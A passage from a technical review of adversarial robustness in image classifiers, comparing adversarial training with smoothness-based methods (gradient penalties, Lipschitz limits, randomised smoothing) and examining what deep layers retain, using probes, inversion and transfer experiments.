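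Jin and colleagues propose a training method that pulls representations in the last block towards their class centres. It also widens the search for perturbations to include ones that change intermediate features only slightly. For ResNet-18, accuracy under LAFEAT rose from 37.1% to 43.1%, with slightly higher clean accuracy. For WideResNet-28-10, it rose only from 41.7% to 43.8%, and accuracy under AutoAttack did not improve. The gains may shrink against an attack designed for the new method.

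### Does a more stable representation mean higher accuracy?

Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) report in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* that robust networks can rank in opposite orders by accuracy and by stability. They trained 48 small networks on 1,000 MNIST images. Three had ordinary training, and the other 45 were each trained against one of three single-step attacks at one of five perturbation budgets.

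The attacks differ in how they scale the gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by ε. The Euclidean attack scales the gradient to a chosen length. The third attack scales the gradient until its largest entry equals ε, so most pixels move by much less. Ismalej and colleagues call this the ℓ∞ attack, although FGSM has the same maximum-norm limit. At the largest budget, the average Euclidean length of the perturbations was 2.63 for FGSM, 1.50 for the Euclidean attack and 0.64 for the ℓ∞ attack.

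To measure stability, they divided the average distance between an image's clean and perturbed representations by the typical distance between the representations of two clean images. They also checked how often an image's clean representation was among the ten clean representations nearest to its perturbed one. Their main results use a three-dimensional map of the penultimate layer's 64 activations.

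Each robust network was tested on the attack used in its training, at the largest budget. The ℓ∞-trained networks lost the least accuracy, 17.3 percentage points, compared with 32.6 for FGSM training and 39.8 for Euclidean training. But their representations were the least stable of the three. Averaged over all three attacks, perturbations moved them by 0.233 of the typical distance, and the clean version was among the ten nearest neighbors only 30% of the time.

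Most of this disagreement disappears when every network faces the same attack. The table gives accuracy at the largest budget, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | Clean images | FGSM | Euclidean attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.3% | 3.8% | 9.2% | 51.4% |
| FGSM | 85.9% | 53.3% | 38.9% | 75.6% |
| Euclidean | 89.7% | 48.5% | 49.9% | 75.8% |
| ℓ∞ | 91.4% | 19.2% | 24.8% | 74.1% |

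The ℓ∞-trained networks have the lowest accuracy of the three kinds of robust network under every attack, including the one used to train them. They looked best because that attack was the easiest to resist. Ismalej and colleagues recognise that the attacks differ in strength, and argue that stability measures make it easier to compare networks across attacks. Accuracy also allows this comparison if every network is tested with the same attack.

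Accuracy and the stability of the representations measure different things, because a representation can move far without crossing a decision boundary, while a small move is sometimes enough to cross one. Under FGSM attacks at the largest budget, ℓ∞ training reduced the loss of accuracy by 16% and the movement of the representations by 28%, relative to ordinary training. FGSM training reduced them by 62% and 50%. In the ordinary networks, FGSM attacks with a budget of 16/255 cut accuracy to 29.6%, yet for about 87% of images, the clean version was still among the ten nearest to the attacked version in the full 64 dimensions.

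Robust training hardly reduced clean accuracy here, and sometimes improved it, as in the earlier experiments with few training digits. These networks are tiny and the attacks are weak, so the results provide little evidence about a ResNet. But the study illustrates the risk, in networks of any size, that a stability score can improve with little benefit to the classifier.

### Poor generalisation to new images

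Adversarially trained networks also tend to overfit. Cianfarani and colleagues' robust WideResNet-28-10 classified 98.2% of perturbed training images correctly but only 44.2% of perturbed test images, a gap of 54 percentage points. On clean images, the gap was 12.4 points for the robust network and 5.1 for the ordinary one.

Overfitting during adversarial training seems to occur mainly in the deep layers. Cianfarani and colleagues tracked each layer's representations of clean images over 100 epochs. The first two of the network's three blocks were close to their final state after ten epochs, whether the network was trained normally, with PGD or with TRADES. From about epoch 30, the loss on perturbed validation images rose while the training loss kept falling. Around the same time, the later layers moved away from their earlier state and were still far from their final one, while the early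 layers hardly changed. With adversarial training, the representations could change sharply from one epoch to the next, especially with large perturbation budgets.

This evidence is based on timing. The study didn't freeze or regularise the deep layers to test whether the gap between training and test images would narrow. It is also possible that the deep layers change because the network is fitting individual images, and that the features causing the poor generalisation are already present earlier.

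Su and colleagues' results on test images are consistent with this. Even in ordinary networks, test images did not collapse onto their class centres as training images did, and robust training widened this gap. Robust accuracy on the test set was below 40%, and the perturbed test images no longer formed the evenly spaced clusters seen in training. A probe fitted to a robust network's representations of its training images would therefore learn from much tighter clusters than those it is tested on. Fitting the probe on images the network has never seen would avoid this problem, and would make it easier to tell whether a probe fails because the layer lacks the information or because the probe learned the wrong boundaries.

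## Does smoothness-based training change deep layers in the same way?

In some respects it does. A network trained with a gradient penalty can respond to images much like an adversarially trained one, with a similar loss of clean accuracy on ImageNet. There is less evidence about what its deep layers contain, but the few experiments that fitted new linear classifiers to smoothness-trained features found no loss of class information. The answer may also depend on the method, because some methods limit changes in the network's output and others limit changes in its features.

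### Penalties on changes in the output

TRADES adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

L(θ, x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

Here p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for image x, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one list of probabilities, p, differs from another, q. It is the sum of p log(p/q) over the classes. If a perturbation changes the probabilities of two classes from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. If the perturbation leaves the probabilities unchanged, the penalty is zero, even when the prediction is wrong.

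Virtual adversarial training uses almost the same penalty, which needs no labels, so it can also train on unlabelled images. The divergence has its minimum, zero, at δ = 0, so its gradient there is zero and can't be used to find an attack direction. The method therefore approximates the divergence by ½ δᵀHδ, where the matrix H describes how sharply the divergence rises in each direction. Repeatedly multiplying a random vector by H and rescaling it turns the vector towards the direction of steepest rise.

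TRADES and PGD training seem to change the penultimate layer's sensitivity in similar ways, even though TRADES did not produce neural collapse. *Beyond Activation Alignment* compared groups of ResNet-18 networks using smooth image warps chosen to affect one group more than another, and measured the difference in how well each group's scores for the true class held up. PGD-trained networks differed from ordinary networks by 0.99 and TRADES networks by 1.22, but PGD and TRADES networks differed from each other by only 0.28. TRADES also searches for perturbations during training, so this comparison can't show the effect of smoothness-based training without an attack.

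### From worst-case loss to a gradient penalty

Gradient penalties need no attack during training. To see why they might work, approximate the loss near an image by a linear function, with g as the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ · g

Under a maximum-norm budget, an attacker can move each value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Each value then adds ε|gᵢ|, so

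max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε‖g‖₁

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. If the budget limits Euclidean length instead, the best perturbation points along the gradient and raises the loss by ε‖g‖₂, where ‖g‖₂ is the gradient's Euclidean length. For a gradient of (3, −4), the two increases are 7ε and 5ε. For any budget, the right measure of the gradient is the dual norm, which is the largest value of δ · g over all perturbations of size 1. To first order, adversarial training is therefore ordinary training plus a penalty on the gradient's dual norm.

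The approximation fails when the loss curves sharply. Suppose that a step of length t in some direction raises the loss by t + 500t². The gradient in that direction is 1, so the linear approximation predicts an increase of 0.01 for a step of 0.01, but the true increase is 0.06. Curvature penalties target this error. One version penalises the change in the gradient over a short step h in the attack's direction z:

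‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²

A small loss gradient also doesn't guarantee stable features. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient is

∇ₓL = Jᵀ(p − y)

where y is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. J is the Jacobian, a table of how fast each class score changes with each pixel value. If the network gives the true class a probability of 99.9%, the entries of p − y are tiny, so the loss gradient can be small even when the scores are very sensitive. A penalty on the sum of the squared entries of J avoids this problem. Researchers can also compute J for a deep layer's features instead of the class scores, which penalises the sensitivity of the representation itself.

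### A gradient penalty on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, compared a gradient penalty with adversarial training on ImageNet. They used a Swin Transformer, a type of vision transformer, and started both methods from an ordinarily trained network. Their training loss was

0.8 · L + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇ₓL‖₁

with ε = 4/255. The constant σ = 0.225 accounts for the rescaling of pixel values before they enter the network. The penalised network saw only clean images, while adversarial training used three steps of PGD. The last column of the table gives the average local linearity error, which measures how far the loss departs from a straight line between randomly perturbed copies of an image.

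| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Local linearity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0036 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% | 0.000019 |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% | 0.000008 |

The penalty achieved 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy at 4/255 with about 60% of the computation. Clean accuracy fell by 6.4 points with the penalty and 7.0 with adversarial training, so the loss doesn't depend on training with perturbed images. But we can't tell without probes whether the deep layers lost class information or the final classifier used it less well.

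The two robust networks also responded to similar parts of the image. In both, the loss gradient was usually larger near edges, with a correlation of 0.57 between the logarithms of gradient size and edge strength, compared with −0.44 in the ordinary network. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues then trained a network to align its class-score gradients with image edges, without penalizing their size. Its robust accuracy was 35.0% and its clean accuracy was 76.8%. Robustness therefore seems to depend on which parts of an image a network responds to, as well as how strongly it responds.

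The linear approximation explains some of the remaining gap. On clean images, the two robust networks had almost the same average curvature relative to gradient size. As the researchers moved the images towards perturbed versions, the gradient and the curvature rose faster in the network trained with the penalty. The penalty had made the loss flat at clean images, but less so a short distance away.

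Results also depended heavily on the activation function. In a ResNet-50 with ReLU, the gradient penalty gave 16.9% clean accuracy and 6.8% robust accuracy. With GELU, a similar function without the sharp corner, these rose to 60.3% and 30.0%. Adversarial training worked about equally well with either. ReLU's slope jumps at zero, so the gradient can change abruptly between nearby images, and small weight updates don't always reduce the penalty smoothly. An earlier failure of gradient penalties may therefore have been due more to the activation function than to smoothness-based training itself.

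On CIFAR-10, the penalty gave higher clean accuracy than adversarial training (77.7% against 69.8%) and slightly lower robust accuracy (39.6% against 42.1%). This is weak evidence that smoothness preserves more information, because the adversarially trained baseline may have been poorly tuned for clean accuracy. The adversarially trained ResNet-18s in Jin and colleagues' comparison had about 81% clean accuracy.

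### Does limited sensitivity mean less information?

A function f has Lipschitz constant L if L is the smallest number for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs. For a linear layer and Euclidean lengths, this is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, meaning the most that the layer can stretch any input. Multiplying the layers' constants together gives an upper bound for the whole network if the activation functions don't stretch distances either.

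That bound can be very loose. Suppose one layer multiplies two features by 2 and 0.5, and the next multiplies them by 0.5 and 2. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the bound is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged.

Different ways of limiting a layer's Lipschitz constant also affect its features differently. The table shows three ways to reduce the constant to 1 for a layer that multiplies one feature by 4 and another by 0.5.

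| Treatment | First feature | Second feature | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | × 4 | × 0.5 | 8 to 1 |
| Divide the whole matrix by 4 | × 1 | × 0.125 | 8 to 1 |
| Cap each multiplier at 1 | × 1 | × 0.5 | 2 to 1 |
| Make the matrix orthogonal | × 1 | × 1 | 1 to 1 |

Spectral normalisation divides the whole matrix, so it shrinks both features by the same factor. The cap shrinks only the first feature, and a penalty on the largest singular value does the same until the two multipliers are equal.

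Every version of the layer is invertible. After the cap, for example, doubling the output recovers the original second feature. A linear probe with no weight penalty would have the same clean accuracy in all four cases. It would also have the same accuracy under attack, because the layer shrinks an input perturbation along with the feature. So limiting a layer's stretch doesn't necessarily remove information, and doesn't by itself make that information more robust. Information becomes harder to recover if a multiplier falls to zero or if something later adds noise.

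To preserve differences between inputs, a layer also needs a lower limit on how much it shrinks them. A function with both limits is called bi-Lipschitz:

a‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ b‖x − x′‖, with a > 0

Smoothness training usually enforces only the upper limit, b.

Limited sensitivity also does not prevent a classifier from drawing complicated boundaries. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, point out that dividing all of a network's class scores by its Lipschitz constant L gives a network with a constant of 1. Each input's highest-scoring class stays the same, so accuracy and robustness do not change. They also trained a network with a constant of at most 1 to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with random labels, which required memorising almost the whole training set. The limit does restrict regression, where the size of the output matters. For example,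 no such network can compute f(x) = 2x.

Dividing the scores by L changes only the last layer. A smoothness limit on the output can therefore leave the deep layers' features unchanged. Béthune and colleagues' networks avoid this by constraining every layer, mostly with orthogonal weight matrices.

If a limit doesn't restrict which boundaries are possible, it must improve robustness by changing which one training prefers. In the earlier example, u is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, v is close to 0 on clean images, and the later layers compute u + 50v. To limit the Lipschitz constant to 1, we can divide this by about 50. The boundary doesn't move, but the output for a clean image is now only ±0.02. For a label y of ±1, the loss is

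ln(1 + exp(−τ · y · f(x)))

where τ is a constant called the temperature. With τ = 1, the usual setting, the loss is 0.683, hardly better than the 0.693 for an output of zero. Using u alone gives a loss of 0.313, so training now has a reason to ignore v. With τ = 1,000, both losses are practically zero and most of that reason disappears.

Béthune and colleagues found the same effect in real networks. Raising the temperature favours accuracy over robustness, and lowering it does the reverse. They attribute much of the poor accuracy of Lipschitz-constrained networks in earlier work to the default temperature of 1. With a well-chosen loss setting, a small network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10. A drop in clean accuracy after Lipschitz training may therefore come from the choice of loss rather than an inability to represent the classes.

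### Penalising the features and retraining the classifier

Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, applied a smoothness penalty to every layer except the final classifier:

(γ/2) · Σ σ_max(W_l)², summed over the hidden layers

Here σ_max(W_l) is the largest singular value of layer l's weights and γ sets the strength of the penalty. They justify it with a lower bound on the Euclidean length of any perturbation that changes a correct prediction:

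length ≥ m(x) / S(x)

where m(x) is the distance from the image's representation to the linear classifier's boundary. S(x) is the largest factor by which the layers below can magnify a small change near x. If the representation is 2 units from the boundary and the layers magnify changes at most 5 times, every successful perturbation has a length of at least 0.4.

The bound applies to any linear classifier on the layer, including a new probe. The scale of the features is irrelevant because multiplying them all by 10 multiplies both m and S by 10, which leaves the bound unchanged. To make a probe more robust, training has to reduce the magnification by a larger factor than it reduces the distance between the classes.

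Yang and colleagues tested this on MNIST digits using a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units. The penalty slightly lowered the network's clean accuracy. They then froze the hidden layer and fitted a new linear classifier to it. With the new classifier, clean accuracy was no lower than for a network trained without the penalty, and fooling the network took larger perturbations. The small loss of accuracy therefore seems to have come from the original classifier, since the class information was still linearly accessible in the hidden layer. Balogh and Jelasity's stitching experiments suggested something similar about adversarially trained networks, though there the gain in clean accuracy came with a loss of robustness.

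A network with one hidden layer is a poor model of a deep one, but ResNet-18 gave similar results on CIFAR-10. The penalty improved both clean accuracy and robustness with supervised training. It also slightly improved both when the researchers trained a network without labels, using Barlow Twins, and then fitted a linear classifier to its features. The gain in robustness came mostly from images that had been easy to perturb into another class.

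These experiments show that smoother features can support a linear classifier at least as well as ordinary ones, but not that this holds at the level of robustness that adversarial training achieves. The study has no adversarially trained network for comparison. Its attack used only the network's predicted labels to search for the shortest successful perturbation, so the distances it found could be longer than the true minimum.

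### Smoothing with noise

Another approach, randomised smoothing, adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and returns the class that the network predicts most often. Mathematically, this class is guaranteed to stay the same under any perturbation up to a certain Euclidean length. The network usually needs training on noisy images, because an ordinary one often misclassifies them.

The same idea works for features. A smoothed feature is the average of the original feature over noise η with standard deviation σ:

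f̂(x) = E[ f(x + η) ]

Averaging shrinks features more when they vary quickly with the input. If f(x) = sin(ωx), the smoothed version is exp(−σ²ω²/2) · sin(ωx). With σ = 0.5, this keeps 88% of the feature's size when ω = 1 but only 1% when ω = 6. The smoothed feature is still proportional to the original, so in theory a probe could rescale it, but even small errors in estimating the average would hide a feature that small.

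Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, applied this to the image encoders of CLIP and two similar models. They kept each encoder frozen, so the results show the effect of smoothing a finished representation. They didn't train the encoder itself to be smoother. Their guarantee depends on how much noise changes the features' direction, measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. First define a score

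S = ½(1 + average cosine similarity between the features of clean and noisy copies)

Then for any perturbation of Euclidean length at most ε, the similarity between the smoothed features of the perturbed image and the original features of the clean image is at least

2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1

provided that Φ⁻¹(S) > ε/σ. As before, Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If noisy copies have an average similarity of 0.8 to the clean image, S is 0.9. With σ = 0.5, the guarantee then keeps the similarity above 0.5 for all perturbations up to a length of 0.30.

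Ordinary encoders are too sensitive to noise for this to guarantee much, so Xia and colleagues trained two add-on networks, one to remove noise from the image and one to correct the features. For CLIP with σ = 0.5, the two networks raised the average guaranteed length from 0.10 to 0.46.

The smoothing reduced accuracy on tasks that need fine distinctions. In a test of matching photographs to captions, CLIP chose a correct caption for 56.1% of images without smoothing. Certified accuracy with a perturbation budget of zero was 51.9% at σ = 0.125, 45.2% at σ = 0.25 and 26.8% at σ = 0.5. The captions were often similar, so a small shift in the features could change the answer. On an easier task with 50 ImageNet classes, certified accuracy was 86.7% at σ = 0.5, compared with 95.9% accuracy before smoothing. These results suggest that noise harms fine distinctions before coarse ones, but the two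 tasks also used different classifiers.

Xia and colleagues compared smoothing with adversarial training in LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. Under one attack with a budget of 16/255, an ordinary encoder with smoothing gave a feature similarity of 0.61 between clean and perturbed images, and LLaVA classified 87.0% of the images correctly. An adversarially trained encoder called TeCoA gave a similarity of 0.59, but accuracy was 33.6%. The gap was much smaller on clean images, where accuracy was 92.4% with smoothing and 88.2% with TeCoA. Similarly stable features can evidently differ greatly in how much useful information they keep under attack.

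The guarantee doesn't cover this attack, because a perturbation of 16/255 on a 224 by 224 pixel image can have a Euclidean length of 24, while the average guaranteed length for CLIP at this noise level was 0.27. Random noise can also make an attack's gradients less useful, which is partly why the defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* looked so strong at first. The 87.0% figure could therefore fall under an attack that averages over more noise.

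### Detecting unfamiliar images

A smooth layer might also lose information that the training task doesn't need, such as what distinguishes unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Gillis, Spadon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* with four WideResNet-28-10 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training. The unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers or images from CIFAR-100.

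They froze each network and fitted three detectors to its penultimate layer. The first uses 32 linear classifiers with weights as close to perpendicular as possible, and treats disagreement between them as a sign that an image is unfamiliar. The second also uses disagreement, but trains the classifiers so that their activations are uncorrelated. The third, which uses no labels, finds 32 directions in which the representations of familiar images hardly vary, and flags images whose representations extend far along them. The table gives the probability that a detector scores a random house-number image as less familiar than a random CIFAR-10 image, so 0.5 is chance. The names of the adversarially trained networks come from a public collection.

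| Network | Clean accuracy | Perpendicular classifiers | Uncorrelated classifiers | No labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.922 | 0.946 | 0.839 |
| Adversarial (Carmon) | 89.7% | 0.872 | 0.908 | 0.622 |
| Adversarial (Gowal) | 89.4% | 0.875 | 0.919 | 0.509 |
| Adversarial (Rebuffi) | 87.4% | 0.836 | 0.893 | 0.577 |

All three detectors did worse on the adversarially trained networks, especially the one that uses no labels. The differences were smaller for CIFAR-100 images, and the uncorrelated classifiers did about as well on two of the robust networks as on the ordinary one.

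The label-free results may exaggerate the loss. That detector measures how far a representation extends in certain directions, so its score depends partly on the representation's overall length. When Gillis and colleagues divided the score by that length, the result for the ordinary network rose from 0.806 to 0.922 in a separate run. They tried this correction only on networks without adversarial training, and it might also remove some of the apparent loss in the robust networks.

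Gillis and colleagues attribute the worse detection to lower feature quality, because clean accuracy was also lower. They acknowledge that adversarial training changes smoothness and feature quality together, so this test can't separate their effects. Four networks are also too few to establish how closely detection follows accuracy. Among the three robust networks, the label-free detector did worst on Gowal's, whose clean accuracy was almost the highest.

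One experiment isolated smoothness by adding spectral normalisation to a small convolutional network trained on five CIFAR-10 classes. The table gives the same measure for house-number images, averaged over ten training runs.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Perpendicular classifiers | Uncorrelated classifiers | No labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.2% | 0.676 | 0.544 | 0.305 |
| With spectral normalisation | 81.1% | 0.641 | 0.576 | 0.315 |
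| With spectral normalisation and a residual connection | 84.0% | 0.737 | 0.628 | 0.202 |

Spectral normalisation alone made little clear difference. Its effects on the three detectors went in different directions and were small compared with the variation between runs. The two groups of classifiers improved more clearly when the researchers also added a residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, and clean accuracy rose as well. Without a network that has the residual connection but no spectral normalisation, we can't tell whether smoothness caused these gains.

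These experiments therefore only partly separate smoothness from feature quality. Spectral normalisation and spectral penalties show that a network can become smoother without losing clean accuracy, but neither experiment reached the robustness of strong adversarial training. The ImageNet gradient penalty came close to that robustness with a similar loss of clean accuracy, but nobody probed the resulting features. Fitting the same linear probes to that study's three Swin Transformers would be a useful next step. If the two robust networks had similar clean probe accuracy, below that of the ordinary network, smoothness would be a likely cause of the loss. If only the adversarially trained network had lower probe accuracy, the perturbed training images would be a more likely cause.

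## Is the lost information destroyed, or can other tasks still use it?

Other tasks can still use much of the lost information. Adversarially trained networks keep a lot of detail in their deep layers that their own classifiers don't use. When researchers fit new linear classifiers to these layers, the classifiers often do better on low-resolution images than ones fitted to an ordinary network, but they usually do worse on tasks that depend on fine detail, such as telling bird species apart.

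Robust networks do worse on the task they were trained for, but this does not necessarily mean that they discard more of each image. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, report that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified 57.9% of clean ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76.1% for an ordinary one. Yet a simple method of reconstructing images from the penultimate layer worked on robust networks and failed on ordinary ones.

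### Reconstructing images from deep layers

The method, called inversion, searches for an image whose representation matches that of a target image.

1. Run the target image x₂ through the network and record its representation R(x₂).
2. Choose a starting image x, which can be random noise or an unrelated photograph.
3. Compute how each pixel value affects the distance ‖R(x) − R(x₂)‖, and move all the pixels a small step in the direction that reduces it.
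4. Repeat step 3. Engstrom and colleagues used 10,000 steps.

Ilyas and colleagues built their datasets of robust features by the same kind of matching.

With an ordinary network, the search easily found an image with almost the same representation as the target, but that image still looked like the starting image. With a robust network, the result looked like the target, though not in every detail. The robust network was trained against changes of up to 3 in Euclidean length, and the starting image had to change by much more than that before its representation came close to the target's. Most of these experiments used nine broad groups of ImageNet classes, such as dogs, birds and insects. Inversion also worked on photographs from outside those groups and on artificial patterns, so the robust network had kept more than the features of its training classes.

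The ordinary network's failure doesn't show that its representation lacks the information. Suppose an image has a visible shape s, which is +1 or −1, and a faint pattern t, which equals 0.01s in every natural image. The ordinary network computes s + 100t and the robust one computes 2s. Both outputs equal 2s on natural images, so the shape can be read perfectly from either.

Starting from an image with s = −1 and t = −0.01, we can use gradient descent to match a representation of +2. In the ordinary network, t has 100 times as much influence as s, so it raises t by about 0.04 and hardly changes s. The representation then matches, but the image still has the wrong shape. In the robust network, only a change of shape can produce a match.

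Inversion therefore shows which parts of an image control the representation, but it is a poor measure of how much information the representation contains. Other researchers have inverted ordinary networks by training a separate decoder or by restricting the search to natural-looking images.

A recognisable reconstruction also doesn't show that the classifier uses the detail in it. Inversion uses all 2,048 numbers in a ResNet-50's penultimate layer. A linear classifier with nine classes computes nine weighted sums of those numbers, and its probabilities depend only on the differences between the sums, so at most eight directions in the representation can affect the answer. The other 2,040 could hold the background, the lighting and the animal's pose without affecting the predicted class.

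### Fisher information and Shannon information

In *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, Terzi, Maggipinto and colleagues (2020) tried to explain how a network could keep so much of an image and still classify it less accurately. They started from the information bottleneck theory, in which a good representation keeps what predicts the label and discards everything else about the input. Robust networks seem to contradict this theory, but Terzi and colleagues argue that adversarial training does reduce information, specifically Fisher information.

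Fisher information measures how easily one could tell from the representation that the input had changed slightly. The representation z must be a little noisy for this to make sense, because without noise even the tiniest change would be detectable. For an image x, the Fisher information is the matrix

S(x) = E[ ∇ₓ log p(z|x) · ∇ₓ log p(z|x)ᵀ ]

If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation s, the Fisher information matrix is JᵀJ/s², where J is the Jacobian of the features with respect to the input. A single feature that multiplies its input by a has Fisher information a²/s², so halving a reduces the Fisher information to a quarter.

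A perturbation of Euclidean length ε can change the distribution of z, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, by at most about

½ ε² λ

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of S(x), which is the Fisher information in the most sensitive direction. Training against the worst perturbation therefore pushes λ down. Random noise of the same length tests the average direction instead. If a CIFAR-10 network were sensitive in only one of its 3,072 input directions, training with random noise would penalise that sensitivity 3,072 times less.

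Shannon's mutual information can stay high while Fisher information falls, because Fisher information measures how well a feature distinguishes an image from its close neighbours, while mutual information depends on how well it distinguishes among all images. Suppose a feature is +1 for every picture of a dog and −1 for every picture of a cat, and small changes to the pictures don't affect it. Its Fisher information is zero at every picture, but with equal numbers of dogs and cats it still carries one bit of mutual information about the animal.

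Terzi and colleagues connect the two through effective information, a quantity proposed by Achille and Soatto. Training on random batches makes a network's weights jitter, so the classifier can't rely on details that the jitter would wipe out. Effective information is the mutual information between the image and the representation that remains after adding noise to the weights. It is approximately

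H(x) − E[ ½ log( (2πe)ᵏ / |F| ) ]

where H(x) is the entropy of the images, F is the Fisher information matrix, |F| is its determinant and k is the number of dimensions. If the representation became half as sensitive in every direction, effective information would fall by one bit per dimension. A network without noise could still be perfectly invertible.

The argument has two gaps. First, adversarial training limits changes in the network's output, but the result about λ concerns the representation. Terzi and colleagues prove that a linear classifier's output has no more Fisher information than the representation it reads, so the output could be stable even if the representation were not. This gap may matter little in practice, because Cianfarani and colleagues found that clean and perturbed images have similar representations in most layers of robust networks.

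The second gap is that the attack penalises the largest eigenvalue, while effective information depends on the determinant, the product of all the eigenvalues. If training changed two eigenvalues from 100 and 0.01 to 1 and 1, the worst-case sensitivity would fall a hundredfold, but the determinant would stay the same.

Terzi and colleagues mostly measured weights. In ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, the weights tolerated more noise as the training budget grew, which they interpret as the weights holding less information about the training data. They also repeated the inversion, adding fresh noise to the weights at every step so that the images would show only details that survive the noise. Some of these "effective images" suggested that the network relied on the colour green to recognise frogs.

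Noise can also make inversion work better. When the researchers drew the weight noise once, at the start, the search converged in about 200 steps instead of 8,000 and gave clearer images. Reconstructions were best at an intermediate training budget, because larger budgets removed detail and smaller ones left the network too irregular for the search to succeed. The quality of a reconstruction evidently depends on how easy the search is as well as on what the layer contains.

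### Linear transfer to other datasets

A more direct test is to use the representation for a new task. Terzi and colleagues took ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, froze them, and fitted a linear classifier for a different dataset. They also retrained the normalisation layer just before the classifier, so the test is slightly more flexible than a strict linear probe. The robust networks were trained with Euclidean perturbation budgets of 1 for the CIFAR datasets and 3 for ImageNet. The table gives accuracy on clean images of the new task.

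| Trained on | New task | Adversarial training | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 44.9% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits | 88.1% | 64.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 58.3% | 36.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 74.5% | 80.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 70.6% | 55.6% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 84.7% |
| ImageNet | House numbers | 76.9% | 50.5% |
| ImageNet | Aircraft models | 33.8% | 36.7% |
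| ImageNet | Bird species | 35.9% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet | Dog breeds | 66.3% | 88.4% |
| ImageNet | Indoor scenes | 63.1% | 72.8% |

The robust networks' deep layers held information that was not needed for the tasks they were trained on. A network trained only to recognise animals and vehicles kept enough information about shapes for a linear classifier to correctly identify 88.1% of handwritten digits.

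Terzi and colleagues explain the pattern by the distance between the old task and the new one. An ordinary network transfers better when the tasks are close, and a robust network transfers better when they are far apart. They measured this with the earth mover's distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one dataset's features into the other's. The distance correlated with the robust network's advantage. They also tested transfer from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes, where the ordinary network scored higher, 84% to 80%, as they had predicted.

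Two results do not fit the account well. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are equally far apart in both directions, but the robust network was about 9 points better in one direction and 6 points worse in the other. Terzi and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-100 is a good stand-in for CIFAR-10 but not the reverse, because a robust network keeps features that an ordinary one would discard, and a more complex task can use them. This seems plausible, since training on ten classes does little to make an ordinary network preserve the differences that separate a hundred. But then the result depends on how finely the labels divide the images, which is different from the distance between the datasets.

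The other exception is the move from ImageNet to CIFAR-10, where the robust network was 9 points better. The ordinary network should have had an advantage there, because both datasets contain photographs of animals and vehicles.

The ordinary networks could also still process unfamiliar images. Terzi and colleagues retrained all the normalisation layers, which rescale and shift each feature, while keeping the other weights below the classifier frozen. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 were transferred to house numbers, this raised the ordinary network's accuracy from about 37% to 90.9% and the robust network's from 58.3% to 91.5%. So the ordinary network's filters could pick out digits well, even though a linear classifier did poorly on the original deep layer.

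### Image resolution and the training budget

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* that the exceptions are better explained by how fine the relevant details are. They trained ResNets of four sizes on ImageNet with nine Euclidean budgets, from 0.01 to 5. For each of 12 datasets, they froze each network's weights and fitted a linear classifier to its penultimate layer, but let the normalisation statistics adapt to the new images.

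When the researchers chose the best network size and budget for each dataset, robust networks had higher average accuracy than standard networks on all 12. The lead was 21 points on CIFAR-100 (81.2% against 60.1%), 14 points on CIFAR-10, and less than a quarter of a point on the texture, flower and pet datasets. To make the comparison fair, they chose the budget with one set of random seeds and measured accuracy with another.

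CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 did best with budgets of 1 to 3, while most of the other datasets needed budgets about ten times smaller. Salman and colleagues think the best budget varies because robust networks learn to ignore small differences, which some tasks depend on. For example, a dataset's two classes might differ only in the brightness of one pixel, by an amount δ. An ordinary network could in principle separate them for any δ, but a network trained to ignore all changes up to ε would struggle if δ were smaller than ε.

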